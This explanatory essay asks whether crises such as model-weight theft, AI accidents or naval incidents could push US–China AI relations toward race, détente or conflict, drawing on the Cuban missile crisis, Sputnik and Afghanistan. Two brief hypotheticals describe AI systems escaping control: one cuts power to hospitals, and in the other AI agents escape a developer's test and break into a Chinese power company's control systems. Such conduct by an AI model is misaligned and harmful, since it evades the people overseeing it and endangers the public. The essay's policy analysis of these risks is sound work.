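# How crises could move US–China AI relations toward race, détente or conflict

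## What it means for a crisis to change AI relations between great powers

An international crisis is a short period in which leaders see a threat to something they value highly and believe they have little time to respond. Some crises leave relations between rival powers much as they were, but after others the rivals arm faster, sign agreements they had refused for years, or fight. The same outcomes are possible in artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that build the strongest systems are mostly in two rival states, the United States and China. Writers on the future of AI often suppose that a sudden event, such as the theft of a leading model or an accident with an AI system, will decide how those two governments treat each other. Testing that idea first requires defining "race" and "crisis", because writers use both words for quite different things.

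### Race, détente and conflict

In a race, each power speeds up its AI development mainly for fear of the other's lead. The motive is what makes it a race. A company that builds a bigger data centre because customers want more computing power is not racing China; a government that waives a safety review so that Beijing does not get there first is. Other writers use the word more loosely. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, work without a single definition, and the editors of their collection point to an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly a system that does a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as people do.)

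Détente is a state in which rivals remain rivals but accept some mutual limits, talks or warning arrangements. The word is French for "loosening", and diplomats used it mainly for the easing of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s. Fairly limited cooperation is enough to qualify. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that the two countries can reduce shared AI risks without broad trust and while competing as hard as before. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping already took one modest step of this kind in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that a human and not an AI must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026).

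Conflict is open coercion between the powers, from acknowledged destructive cyberattacks to war. Spying, tariffs and export controls fall short of it, even when their targets see them as hostile. Unacknowledged sabotage also falls short, which makes the boundary hard to apply, because a state that sabotaged a rival's AI programme to slow it down would have good reason to deny it.

At the end of 2026 the United States and China are in a race, with some elements of détente. Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September they agreed to set up an incident channel, through which either government could warn or question the other about a dangerous event, but it was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent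 said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains that promise, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. About two weeks after the meeting, US agencies warned American firms about doing business in China, days after Washington had unveiled new 20% tariffs, and China announced plans to restrict exports of humanoid robots, according to Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. The two countries' trade truce runs only to 10 January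 2027.

### Triggers and slow pressures

A trigger is a discrete event, meaning one that can be dated, after which relations move, or could move, from one of these states to another. The definition includes crises after which nothing changed, because studying only the events that changed relations would guarantee the finding that crises change relations.

Triggers change relations that slower pressures have already made liable to change. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House study of how past crises led to new rules, distinguishes slow-moving stresses, such as dependence on a scarce resource, from fast-moving triggers, such as a technical failure or a malicious attack. China's supply of computing power is a slow-moving stress. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that Chinese AI firms get about 24% of their computing power from data centres abroad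 and another 22% from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. No single event produced that dependence, but it determines how severely an event can affect Chinese firms. After the November rules, for example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia.

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives three examples of events that upset an American president's foreign policy. The attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce US commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but still failed to plan for them. Because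 Chorev and Predd chose cases in which the event mattered, their examples show that an event can overturn a strategy, but not how often this happens.

AI scenarios draw on four kinds of trigger. The first is an espionage revelation, in which a government discovers that its rival has been stealing AI secrets, for instance by copying a leading model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. The second is a warning shot, an event that makes extreme future AI risks plain to decision-makers without itself being a global catastrophe. An example would be an AI system cutting power to hospitals in several countries before engineers regain control of it. The third is a military incident, which might be a collision between an American destroyer and a self-steering Chinese drone boat. The fourth is a capability surprise, the sudden discovery that a rival, or one's own developer,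 has a far stronger AI system than expected. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 was one such surprise, and it intensified the "arms race", according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

One event can belong to more than one kind. Claude Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic announced in spring 2026, surprised officials with its skill at finding software weaknesses, and that skill also gave them some idea of what later systems might do.

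### How a crisis moves relations

Once a trigger has occurred, relations can move in at least four ways, and they pull in different directions.

A crisis may teach both sides that they share a danger, which favours agreement. *Before parity*, an essay in China Books Review, argues that this happened with Mythos. Hopes for the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing had been sinking, and the model gave the meeting a renewed purpose. That is one essayist's reading, written before the summit, but the logic is sound. Chan points out that terrorists and criminal networks could turn powerful AI against either country, to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. When the threat comes from a third party, the two governments can cooperate without either admitting to anything or giving up an advantage over the other. The Chatham House researchers find something similar in the financial crisis of 2007–08,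 when banks failed in all the major economies at once and governments therefore wanted much the same thing.

Alternatively, one side learns something, usually unwelcome, about the other's power or intentions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, drew this kind of lesson from AI's growing power in cyberspace. He wrote in a Financial Times article, quoted in the NonZero Newsletter, that American security "depends on maximizing the US lead over China in AI", and he called for tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. At the extreme, such news could lead to a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage rather than to answer an imminent assault. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear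 deterrent. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, adds that this could happen even if the belief is false.

Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes mainly from not knowing what a rival has, so clearer information could steady relations, even when that rival is advancing quickly. She may be right about information in general, but crises disproportionately involve alarming information, because discovering that a rival is weaker or friendlier than expected seldom causes one.

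Leaders also come under domestic pressure. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets had been compromised. Trump played the matter down, but members of Congress did not. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that the aftermath could still set off a major escalation. Both presidents wanted calm but had to worry about people at home who did not. Negotiating hurts a leader politically when the country appears to have been robbed or attacked, while an opponent who calls for retaliation risks very little.

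Domestic pressure does not always favour escalation. In the same month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the risk of humans losing control to superintelligence. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development. The effect of domestic pressure depends largely on whether voters fear AI or the rival country. After a theft or a clash at sea, they are likely to fear the rival country, so the pressure often favours escalation.

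Finally, a crisis may briefly allow proposals that are already prepared to pass. The Chatham House researchers describe how emergencies concentrate authority in a few officials, who can then bypass the people who would normally block them. This opportunity ends when attention moves on. The proposals that pass are mostly ones that had already been drafted, since crises speed up the use of existing institutions and rarely create new ones. After the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017, very little international governance followed, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

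Some of the drafting for US–China cooperation on AI already exists. Sisson notes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Before the May summit, Chan proposed non-binding safety guidelines, limited sharing of information about misuse, and an emergency hotline.

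Hawks also have proposals ready, and McGuire's export controls could go through the same opening. But an opening helps agreements more than measures that one side can take alone, provided that somebody has written the agreement beforehand. A government can tighten export controls at any time without asking its rival, while an agreement requires both governments to be willing at the same time, which is rare.

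In a crisis, several of these processes happen at once, and which one prevails depends in large part on attribution, or finding out who or what caused an attack or accident. Suppose that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, break into the control systems of a Chinese power company. If investigators can show within days that the agents escaped from an American developer's test, Beijing and Washington face a shared danger. Otherwise, Beijing would probably see the break-in as a sign of American intentions. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this case in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and noted that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

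### Crises as branch points

A branch point is the moment in a written scenario at which the story splits into different endings. Writers like to put a crisis there because it has a date, involves few people and requires a decision, and because readers can then compare two endings that share the same past. Planners can also use the crisis to ask officials what they would do. The best-known example is *AI 2027*. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since argued for another ending, a verified US–China deal, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

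In a story about a crisis, one vivid event hides slow causes. If the two powers sign a treaty after an accident, readers remember the accident and forget the years of unofficial talks and the draft treaty already written before the accident. They may also conclude that there would have been no treaty without the accident, though nothing in the story supports that.

Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose that a forecaster puts the chance of a serious AI accident in the next three years at 40%. She thinks that the United States and China would agree on limits with a probability of 30% if it happens and 20% if it does not. Her overall probability of agreement is then

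0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24.

If accidents were impossible, the probability of agreement would be 0.20 rather than 0.24, so the possibility of an accident adds only four percentage points. No accident occurs in half of the cases in which the powers agree (0.12 out of 0.24), so a writer who always puts an accident before the agreement leaves out half of those cases. A forecaster needs to know how much an accident changes the chance of agreement, here from 20% to 30%, and a single scenario, however well written, cannot show this.

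Past crises can say something about that gap, if one puts the same four questions to each of them:

1. What did each side learn? If both learned of a common danger, the prospects differ from those after a crisis in which one side learned that the other was ahead.
2. Who was blamed? The answer depends on attribution, and on how much leaders and newspapers wanted a culprit.
3. What talks or channels already existed? An agreement that follows a crisis by a few months may owe more to the negotiators who had been at work for years.
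4. How did relations stand one year later, and five years later? A thaw can be over within months, and a treaty can take longer than a year to negotiate.

Judgments about a crisis's effect after five years need the most caution, because governments change and other crises occur in that time. Nobody can yet make that judgment about the events of 2026.

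## The Cuban missile crisis and the agreements of 1963

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had signed one agreement setting up a direct line between their capitals and another banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Diplomats had been working on both ideas before the United States discovered the missiles, and the nuclear arms race continued after the agreements were signed. Even so, this is the most encouraging past crisis for people who think a scare over AI could bring Washington and Beijing together.

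### From the photographs to the settlement

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites under construction in Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been shipping weapons to the island that year, partly to make up for his country's shortage of missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil. President John F. Kennedy called together a small group of advisers, who met in secret for the first week. Almost all of them, including the heads of the armed forces, recommended air strikes, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. They did not know that more than a hundred Soviet nuclear missiles for battlefield use had already reached Cuba, because American intelligence had missed them, as the historian Jon Buchleiter points out in *Crises as Catalysts*. Soviet troops might have fired those missiles if the United States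 had attacked.

Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead and announced it on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war under international law. By 25 October most Soviet ships had turned away and apparently only tankers were still heading for Cuba, according to an intelligence note in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*. The blockade gave both leaders time but did not remove the missiles already on the island, where work on the sites continued.

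The worst day was 27 October, when there were three military encounters that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had planned. A Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska by mistake, and both sides sent up fighters. In the Atlantic, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Crew members later said that the captain had considered firing it until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though their accounts differ.

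On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy replied that work on the missile sites in Cuba had to stop first. He was willing to discuss a wider détente in Europe later, but thought that tying it to Cuba would make the crisis worse. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would go too, as long as nobody called it a trade. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October. Unredacted (2010), a blog about declassified documents, notes that the ten letters between the two leaders contain no trace of the deal over the Jupiters.

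The settlement was informal. Fidel Castro refused to admit the United Nations inspectors Khrushchev had promised, so the Americans checked the withdrawal from the air and counted missiles on the decks of departing ships. The US promise not to invade Cuba never became a treaty. A later US memorandum, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, described the understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down".

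Because the Turkish part of the deal stayed secret, the public thought that Khrushchev had simply given way to superior force. Kennedy encouraged this view. In November he told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the United States had prevailed in Cuba because its forces were stronger, and that the West should strengthen them further, according to James Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), an essay on Cold War arms control. Military pressure did matter, but so did the concession on Turkey, which Kennedy left out of his account.

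### The hotline and the test ban

During the crisis a message between the leaders could take hours to arrive. On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed measures against accidental war, including a permanent communications link, to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. American and Soviet representatives signed the hotline agreement there on 20 June 1963.

The hotline used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular legend. A telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected them, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the governments preferred text because it gave each leader time to read carefully and answer, while a telephone call would have depended on rapid translation. The first test message, sent on 30 August, was a sentence about a quick brown fox that used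 every letter on the machine.

The test ban moved ahead during the same summer. In a June speech at American University, Kennedy called for less Cold War tension and a new effort at the test-ban talks. Khrushchev described it as the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt", according to a documentary history by the National Security Archive (2003), a research institute. In July he signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Moscow on 15 July and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty 21 days later, on 5 August. The negotiators were drawing on nearly a decade of discussion, according to the oral historians at ADST (2016), so the speed of the final talks was misleading. The US Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

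Many accounts also link the crisis to two later agreements. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In 1972 the superpowers froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and banned nationwide missile defences. The crisis's influence on these agreements is harder to find. In Cameron's account, China's first nuclear test in October 1964, followed by signs that India might also build a bomb, pushed the superpowers towards the 1968 treaty. In the second half of 1966 Washington quietly dropped a plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles, which Moscow feared would bring West Germany closer to nuclear weapons, and Moscow accepted West Germany's place on a NATO committee for nuclear planning. The Cuban crisis may have made such bargaining easier, but by then the two governments had a more recent worry, the spread of nuclear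 weapons to more countries.

### Did the crisis cause the agreements?

Both leaders connected the crisis with arms control. On 28 October, the day of the settlement, Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to keep discussing nuclear disarmament and the relaxation of tension. Kennedy answered at once that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger" and named a test ban as one of his priorities. Both passages are in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about nuclear tests on 19 December. In his reply, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy said he hoped the Soviet suggestions would begin to move them toward an agreement.

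Khrushchev's change of terms on inspections is stronger evidence than such letters, since both leaders had every reason to sound peaceable after the crisis. Since late 1961 he had refused all inspections of suspected nuclear tests on Soviet soil. After the crisis he offered two or three a year as a political concession, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) that appeared online in 2025. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, argues that failure in Cuba had convinced Khrushchev that confrontation would get him no further.

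The hotline is the best evidence that the crisis helped cause the agreements, although the idea was older. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* reports that the United States proposed rapid communications between heads of government in April 1962, as part of a draft disarmament treaty, and that the Soviet Union added a similar clause to its own draft in July. Both sides therefore wanted better communications three months before the crisis. But the Soviet clause was inseparable from a programme for general and complete disarmament, which had little chance of success. In its paper of December 1962, the United States said that governments could adopt such measures one at a time, and six months later Moscow agreed to the hotline as a separate measure. Cuba had shown both leaders the danger of slow messages, and that seems to have been enough to separate the hotline from the wider disarmament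 plan.

The test ban is a harder case, mainly because its history was much longer. Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers exploded 231 devices in the atmosphere. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. As public alarm grew, scientists from East and West met in Geneva in 1958. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect most underground explosions above five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The three governments stopped testing and opened negotiations that October.

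By the spring of 1960 the superpowers were close to a partial agreement on nuclear testing. Then, on 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 over its territory, ending hopes of settling the remaining questions at a summit in Paris. The following year Khrushchev resumed testing during a crisis over the status of West Berlin, and the superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Of the three crises that affected the negotiations in three years, the first two did harm and only the last, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, helped.

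The crisis also did not resolve the main disagreement, which was about inspections. The Americans believed that instruments alone could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so they wanted to visit suspicious sites. They first asked for 20 visits a year. Later they regarded eight to ten as enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and Khrushchev disliked the whole idea of inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

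The negotiators avoided the problem of on-site inspections by banning tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect cheating without entering the other's territory. The treaty still allowed underground tests. The United States had proposed a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Buchleiter, who argues that crises act as catalysts for arms control, puts great weight on this preparation. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded by Kennedy's administration in September 1961, had helped to work out a limited ban without on-site inspections before the crisis, when the talks seemed hopeless. Its proposals became the basis of the treaty.

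Both governments also had reasons for a treaty that had little to do with Cuba. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and he worried most about China. His advisers hoped that a treaty would isolate Beijing if it tested a bomb, and he told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest. He feared a West German bomb. On Trachtenberg's reading, the treaty belonged to a "web of understandings" in which West Germany stayed without nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone. A ban on open-air tests would make it much harder for a country that had never tested a bomb to develop one.

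The dates fit this mixed account better than one in which fear alone produced the treaty. Khrushchev could have accepted a limited ban in November 1962, but he rejected one out of hand until the late spring of 1963. The National Security Archive credits Kennedy's speech and secret messages between the leaders with breaking the deadlock. The crisis probably brought the treaty forward, and it may have been necessary for Khrushchev's change of course, but the text and much of the motive predated it. There is a stronger case that the crisis led to the hotline, because it exposed the problem that the agreement addressed.

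### The arms race after 1963

A year after the crisis, both agreements were in force and relations were plainly better. After five years, relations were mixed. The superpowers were working together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in June 1967 they had used the hotline almost two dozen times during the Six-Day War, partly to explain American fleet movements that Moscow might have taken for a threat. But they were also supporting opposite sides in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union was rapidly building missiles.

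In October 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen launchers for intercontinental missiles. By 1970, according to common estimates, it had about 1,300. The American force had levelled off at 1,054 in 1967, so within eight years the Soviet Union had gone from far behind to ahead in this category. It is uncertain how much of this buildup was due to the Cuban crisis, since some of the missiles were already in development when it began. But soon afterwards the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and such a public retreat very likely played some part in the decisions that followed.

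Washington did not slow down either. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told the Senate that the test ban could increase the American lead, because the United States was better at underground testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, dropped their opposition to the treaty after the White House accepted their conditions on further tests. Underground tests then became routine. The largest American one, in November 1971, had a force of just under five megatons and tested a warhead for a missile-defence system, according to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*. Underground testing continued for about three decades after the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

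The test ban treaty greatly benefited public health by ending American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but it did little to limit the arms race. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers were in a race and a détente at the same time. They talked more and accepted a few limits, but they also built many more weapons.

### Cuba as a model for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, compares the present with the years before the 1962 missile crisis. He expects a similar confrontation over Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and wants the United States and China to move to détente before it happens. He notes that the Soviets did not feel ready to discuss limits on their weapons until they had caught up, but he thinks China should want limits now, because it is behind in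 AI and so exposed to an American attack.

The Soviet record does not support Ferguson on this point. The Soviet Union was also behind and exposed in 1962, and it responded by building missiles for most of a decade. It signed a hotline agreement and a test ban while it was still weak, but neither stopped it from catching up. If Chinese leaders reason similarly, they will find a warning channel much easier to accept than a freeze that leaves the United States ahead. An American attack may seem more likely to them than it did to Khrushchev's successors, which would help Ferguson's case, but he offers little evidence that Beijing would respond by accepting limits.

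Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, treat the Cuban missile crisis as something to avoid. They worry that Beijing could come to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule and react with extreme measures, so they want Washington to reassure it early. They cite the Cold War hotlines and arms treaties as evidence that rivals can compete and cooperate at once. This is more sensible than hoping that a similar scare would lead to cooperation. People can study Cuba as a path to détente only because it did not end in nuclear war, and that was partly luck, since the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov reportedly had to argue against firing his submarine's nuclear torpedo. Any estimate of what a similar crisis would do to US–China relations has to include the possibility that it escalates to war.

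The Brookings article uses the crisis to ask what an AI system would have recommended in Kennedy's place. A system trained on the military doctrine of the day might well have advised air strikes, as nearly all of his human advisers did. The article accepts that a very good system might have counselled restraint, so the thought experiment shows little about how AI systems would behave in a crisis. But it leads the article to propose that the 2024 promise by Biden and Xi to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons should also cover conventional attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces, because Kennedy was deciding whether to order such an attack.

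The most obvious difference between the Cuban missiles and AI is that AI is harder to inspect. In Cuba, aircraft could photograph the missiles, and sailors could count them on the way out. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that missiles and warheads have signatures that others can detect, while nobody can count algorithms or be sure of everything that one can do. A government that said it had deleted a dangerous model would also struggle to prove that no copy remained, because the weights fit on ordinary storage devices.

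Some AI limits may be easier to check. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest regulating things that outsiders can observe, such as the size and weight of an autonomous weapon, or restricting the hardware AI runs on. They also note that the 1972 agreements had no inspectors, because each side relied on its own intelligence services. The negotiators of 1963 had likewise banned only what they could monitor from a distance. An AI agreement on the same principle might cover large data centres but not the software inside them. It would have a similar weakness, since work could continue on whatever the agreement left out.

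China's leaders may also fear inspectors, as Khrushchev did. Lamberth and Scharre cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on a dilemma in arms control, which is that a state open enough to prove it is keeping its word can also reveal its vulnerabilities to a rival. Foreign experts inside Chinese data centres would learn how much computing power China lacks. American companies would have their own objections to letting Chinese experts into theirs.

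Leaders in 1962 also understood the danger of nuclear weapons better than leaders today understand the danger of AI. The United States had destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons in 1945, and the tests of the 1950s had taught the public about fallout. With nuclear weapons, Sullivan writes, "you basically knew what you were dealing with". AI experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is a few years away or AI is a normal technology that will take decades to spread. Kennedy and Khrushchev only had to recognize that a danger they understood was close. Leaders in an AI crisis might first have to be convinced that the danger exists, and they could draw opposite conclusions from the same event.

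Neither difficulty rules out a hotline. The 1963 agreement, preserved in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), contains no inspection clause. It made each government responsible for the equipment on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. An annex covered cables, encoding machines and bills. Neither side had to reveal anything about its weapons, trust what the other said about them, or agree on how likely war was. A US–China hotline for AI incidents could work on the same terms, so the hotline is the part of the 1963 precedent that carries over best.

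But leaders can use a hotline to share only what they know. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson knew where his own fleet was and could tell Moscow. In LaRoche's case of the Chinese power company, an American president might need days to find out whose agents they were, and an early denial that turned out to be false could do more harm than silence. The hotline would need technical staff with the authority to get answers from private developers. The operators of 1963 did not have this problem because governments owned the missiles.

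A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. North Korea did not answer the lines from Seoul between February 2016 and January 2018. South Korea and China opened lines between their navies and air forces in 2008 and have reportedly used them only a handful of times, never to rehearse a crisis. Washington and Beijing have had a line between their leaders since 1998, so a new channel would add little unless both governments used it in ordinary times, as the operators in Washington and Moscow did by testing theirs every day.

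## Sputnik, the invasion of Afghanistan and the 1983 war scare

Three Cold War shocks suggest that another scare like the Cuban missile crisis might not bring the United States and Russia back to nuclear arms control, though Bidgood notes in *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?* (2024) that some think one may be needed. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 sped up the arms race, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended a détente that was already weakening. The war scare of 1983 came before a major treaty, but four years separated them, and historians disagree about how much of a scare there was.

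### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It did little except transmit radio beeps, but the rocket that launched it was a modified R-7, a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. A month later the Soviet Union launched a second Sputnik weighing about half a tonne. A rocket that could lift that much into orbit could also carry a bomb over a long distance.

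The government was less surprised than the public. CIA analysts had reported in June that a launch was imminent and that it pointed towards missiles able to reach the United States. But Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, announced that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon". Many Americans took Sputnik as proof that Soviet missiles were ready to fire, according to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, and President Dwight Eisenhower seemed out of touch when he tried to calm them. Not everyone panicked, however, and *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears* shows that some people who wrote to newspapers and magazines defended Eisenhower or scolded his critics. Politicians may have been more frightened than their voters, or may have found the fear politically useful.

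In November a committee under the businessman Rowan Gaither gave Eisenhower a secret report that forecast a mortal threat from 1959. Such forecasts led to the belief in a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that this belief came from comparing the missiles the United States planned to build with those analysts expected the Soviet Union to build. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, admits that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis, but mainly blames the impression that Soviet rockets had made on analysts, legislators and the public. The agency had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but the explanation is plausible, because the launch was public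 and hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union knew how few missiles it had.

John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. By September 1961, when he was president, new intelligence, much of it from satellite photographs, had largely discredited the idea. That month's secret estimate, now published as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, attributed the image of Soviet missile strength to propaganda. The Soviet Union's ability to attack the United States lay mostly in its bombers and submarines. The analysts estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the true number was probably lower.

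By then the programmes that the fear had started were well under way. In 1958 the United States founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military technology, and the civilian space agency NASA, and Congress funded science and language teaching. Eisenhower raised missile spending, although he ignored most of the Gaither committee's advice. Kennedy sped up the missile programmes early in 1961 and did not slow them down when the new estimate showed that the Soviet Union was behind. In October 1961 his deputy secretary of defense exposed Khrushchev's bluff by announcing publicly that the United States was well ahead, and a year later Khrushchev had missiles in Cuba.

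Sputnik's effect would have looked more encouraging after a year than it did later, because the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 and the talks on a test ban were just beginning. Fear of fallout was the main cause of both, but Sputnik also contributed. It had led Eisenhower to bring independent scientists into the White House, and in the spring of 1958 they told him that a ban could be monitored and would serve US interests. Until then he had heard mainly from officials who opposed one.

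In 1957 Washington and Moscow had few channels for clearing up the missile question, and Khrushchev gained from leaving it unclear. Launching a satellite was not an offence, so Americans could hardly accuse Moscow of one. Many blamed Eisenhower instead, and the Democrats found they could win votes by demanding more missiles.

The error about missiles took four years to correct, and a surprising AI model could lead to the same mistake. An impressive test result shows that a laboratory can build a system, but it gives little indication of how many copies the rival can run or whether its armed forces have any use for them.

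### Afghanistan and the end of détente

Détente was in trouble well before Soviet troops seized Kabul in the last week of December 1979. The Soviet Union and Cuba had intervened in the wars in Angola and Ethiopia, and since 1977 the Soviet Union had been deploying new missiles aimed at western Europe. NATO responded on 12 December 1979 by deciding to station 572 American missiles there, while offering talks. That day a small group of Soviet leaders approved the invasion, probably having concluded that détente had little left to offer them.

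The troubles of the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, gave them some reason to think so. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev had signed it in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250, but the US Senate had not approved it. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate. A press report from that week, kept in the CIA's files, makes clear that the treaty stayed on the Senate's calendar, though many accounts say that Carter withdrew it. The report also makes clear that polls of undecided senators had pointed to a possible defeat before the invasion. Ronald Reagan, then running for president, said that the crisis had given Carter a convenient way to avoid losing the vote. Reagan was not a neutral observer, but the polls gave his claim some support.

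Moscow saw the invasion as a rescue of Communist rule in Afghanistan. Afghan Communists had taken power in April 1978 and then quarrelled while much of the country rose against them. In October 1979 followers of Hafizullah Amin killed the leader Moscow preferred. By the winter the Afghan army was mutinying, and a hostile Islamic government on the Soviet border had become a real prospect, according to the State Department's *The Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan and the U.S. Response, 1978–1980*. Soviet troops killed Amin and replaced him with a more obedient leader.

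Carter saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as the first step in a larger advance. He said on television that it had changed his view of Soviet aims more than anything else during his presidency, and in January he promised to defend Middle Eastern oil against Soviet power. Soviet documents released since the Cold War offer little evidence that Moscow planned to advance on the Gulf. Carter also recalled his ambassador, stopped exports of grain and high technology, and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, as *U.S.-Russia Detente Ends* recounts. The United States had been sending the insurgents non-lethal aid since mid-1979, and it now began to arm them. The Soviet army nevertheless stayed until 1989. Reagan lifted the grain embargo in 1981, largely to help American farmers.

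It was clear who was responsible for the invasion of Afghanistan, and the two governments could communicate through a hotline, embassies and experienced negotiators. Yet when Washington asked about the Soviet forces moving into Afghanistan before the invasion, Moscow ignored the question. Channels that can clear up a misunderstanding don't restrain a government that has already decided to act.

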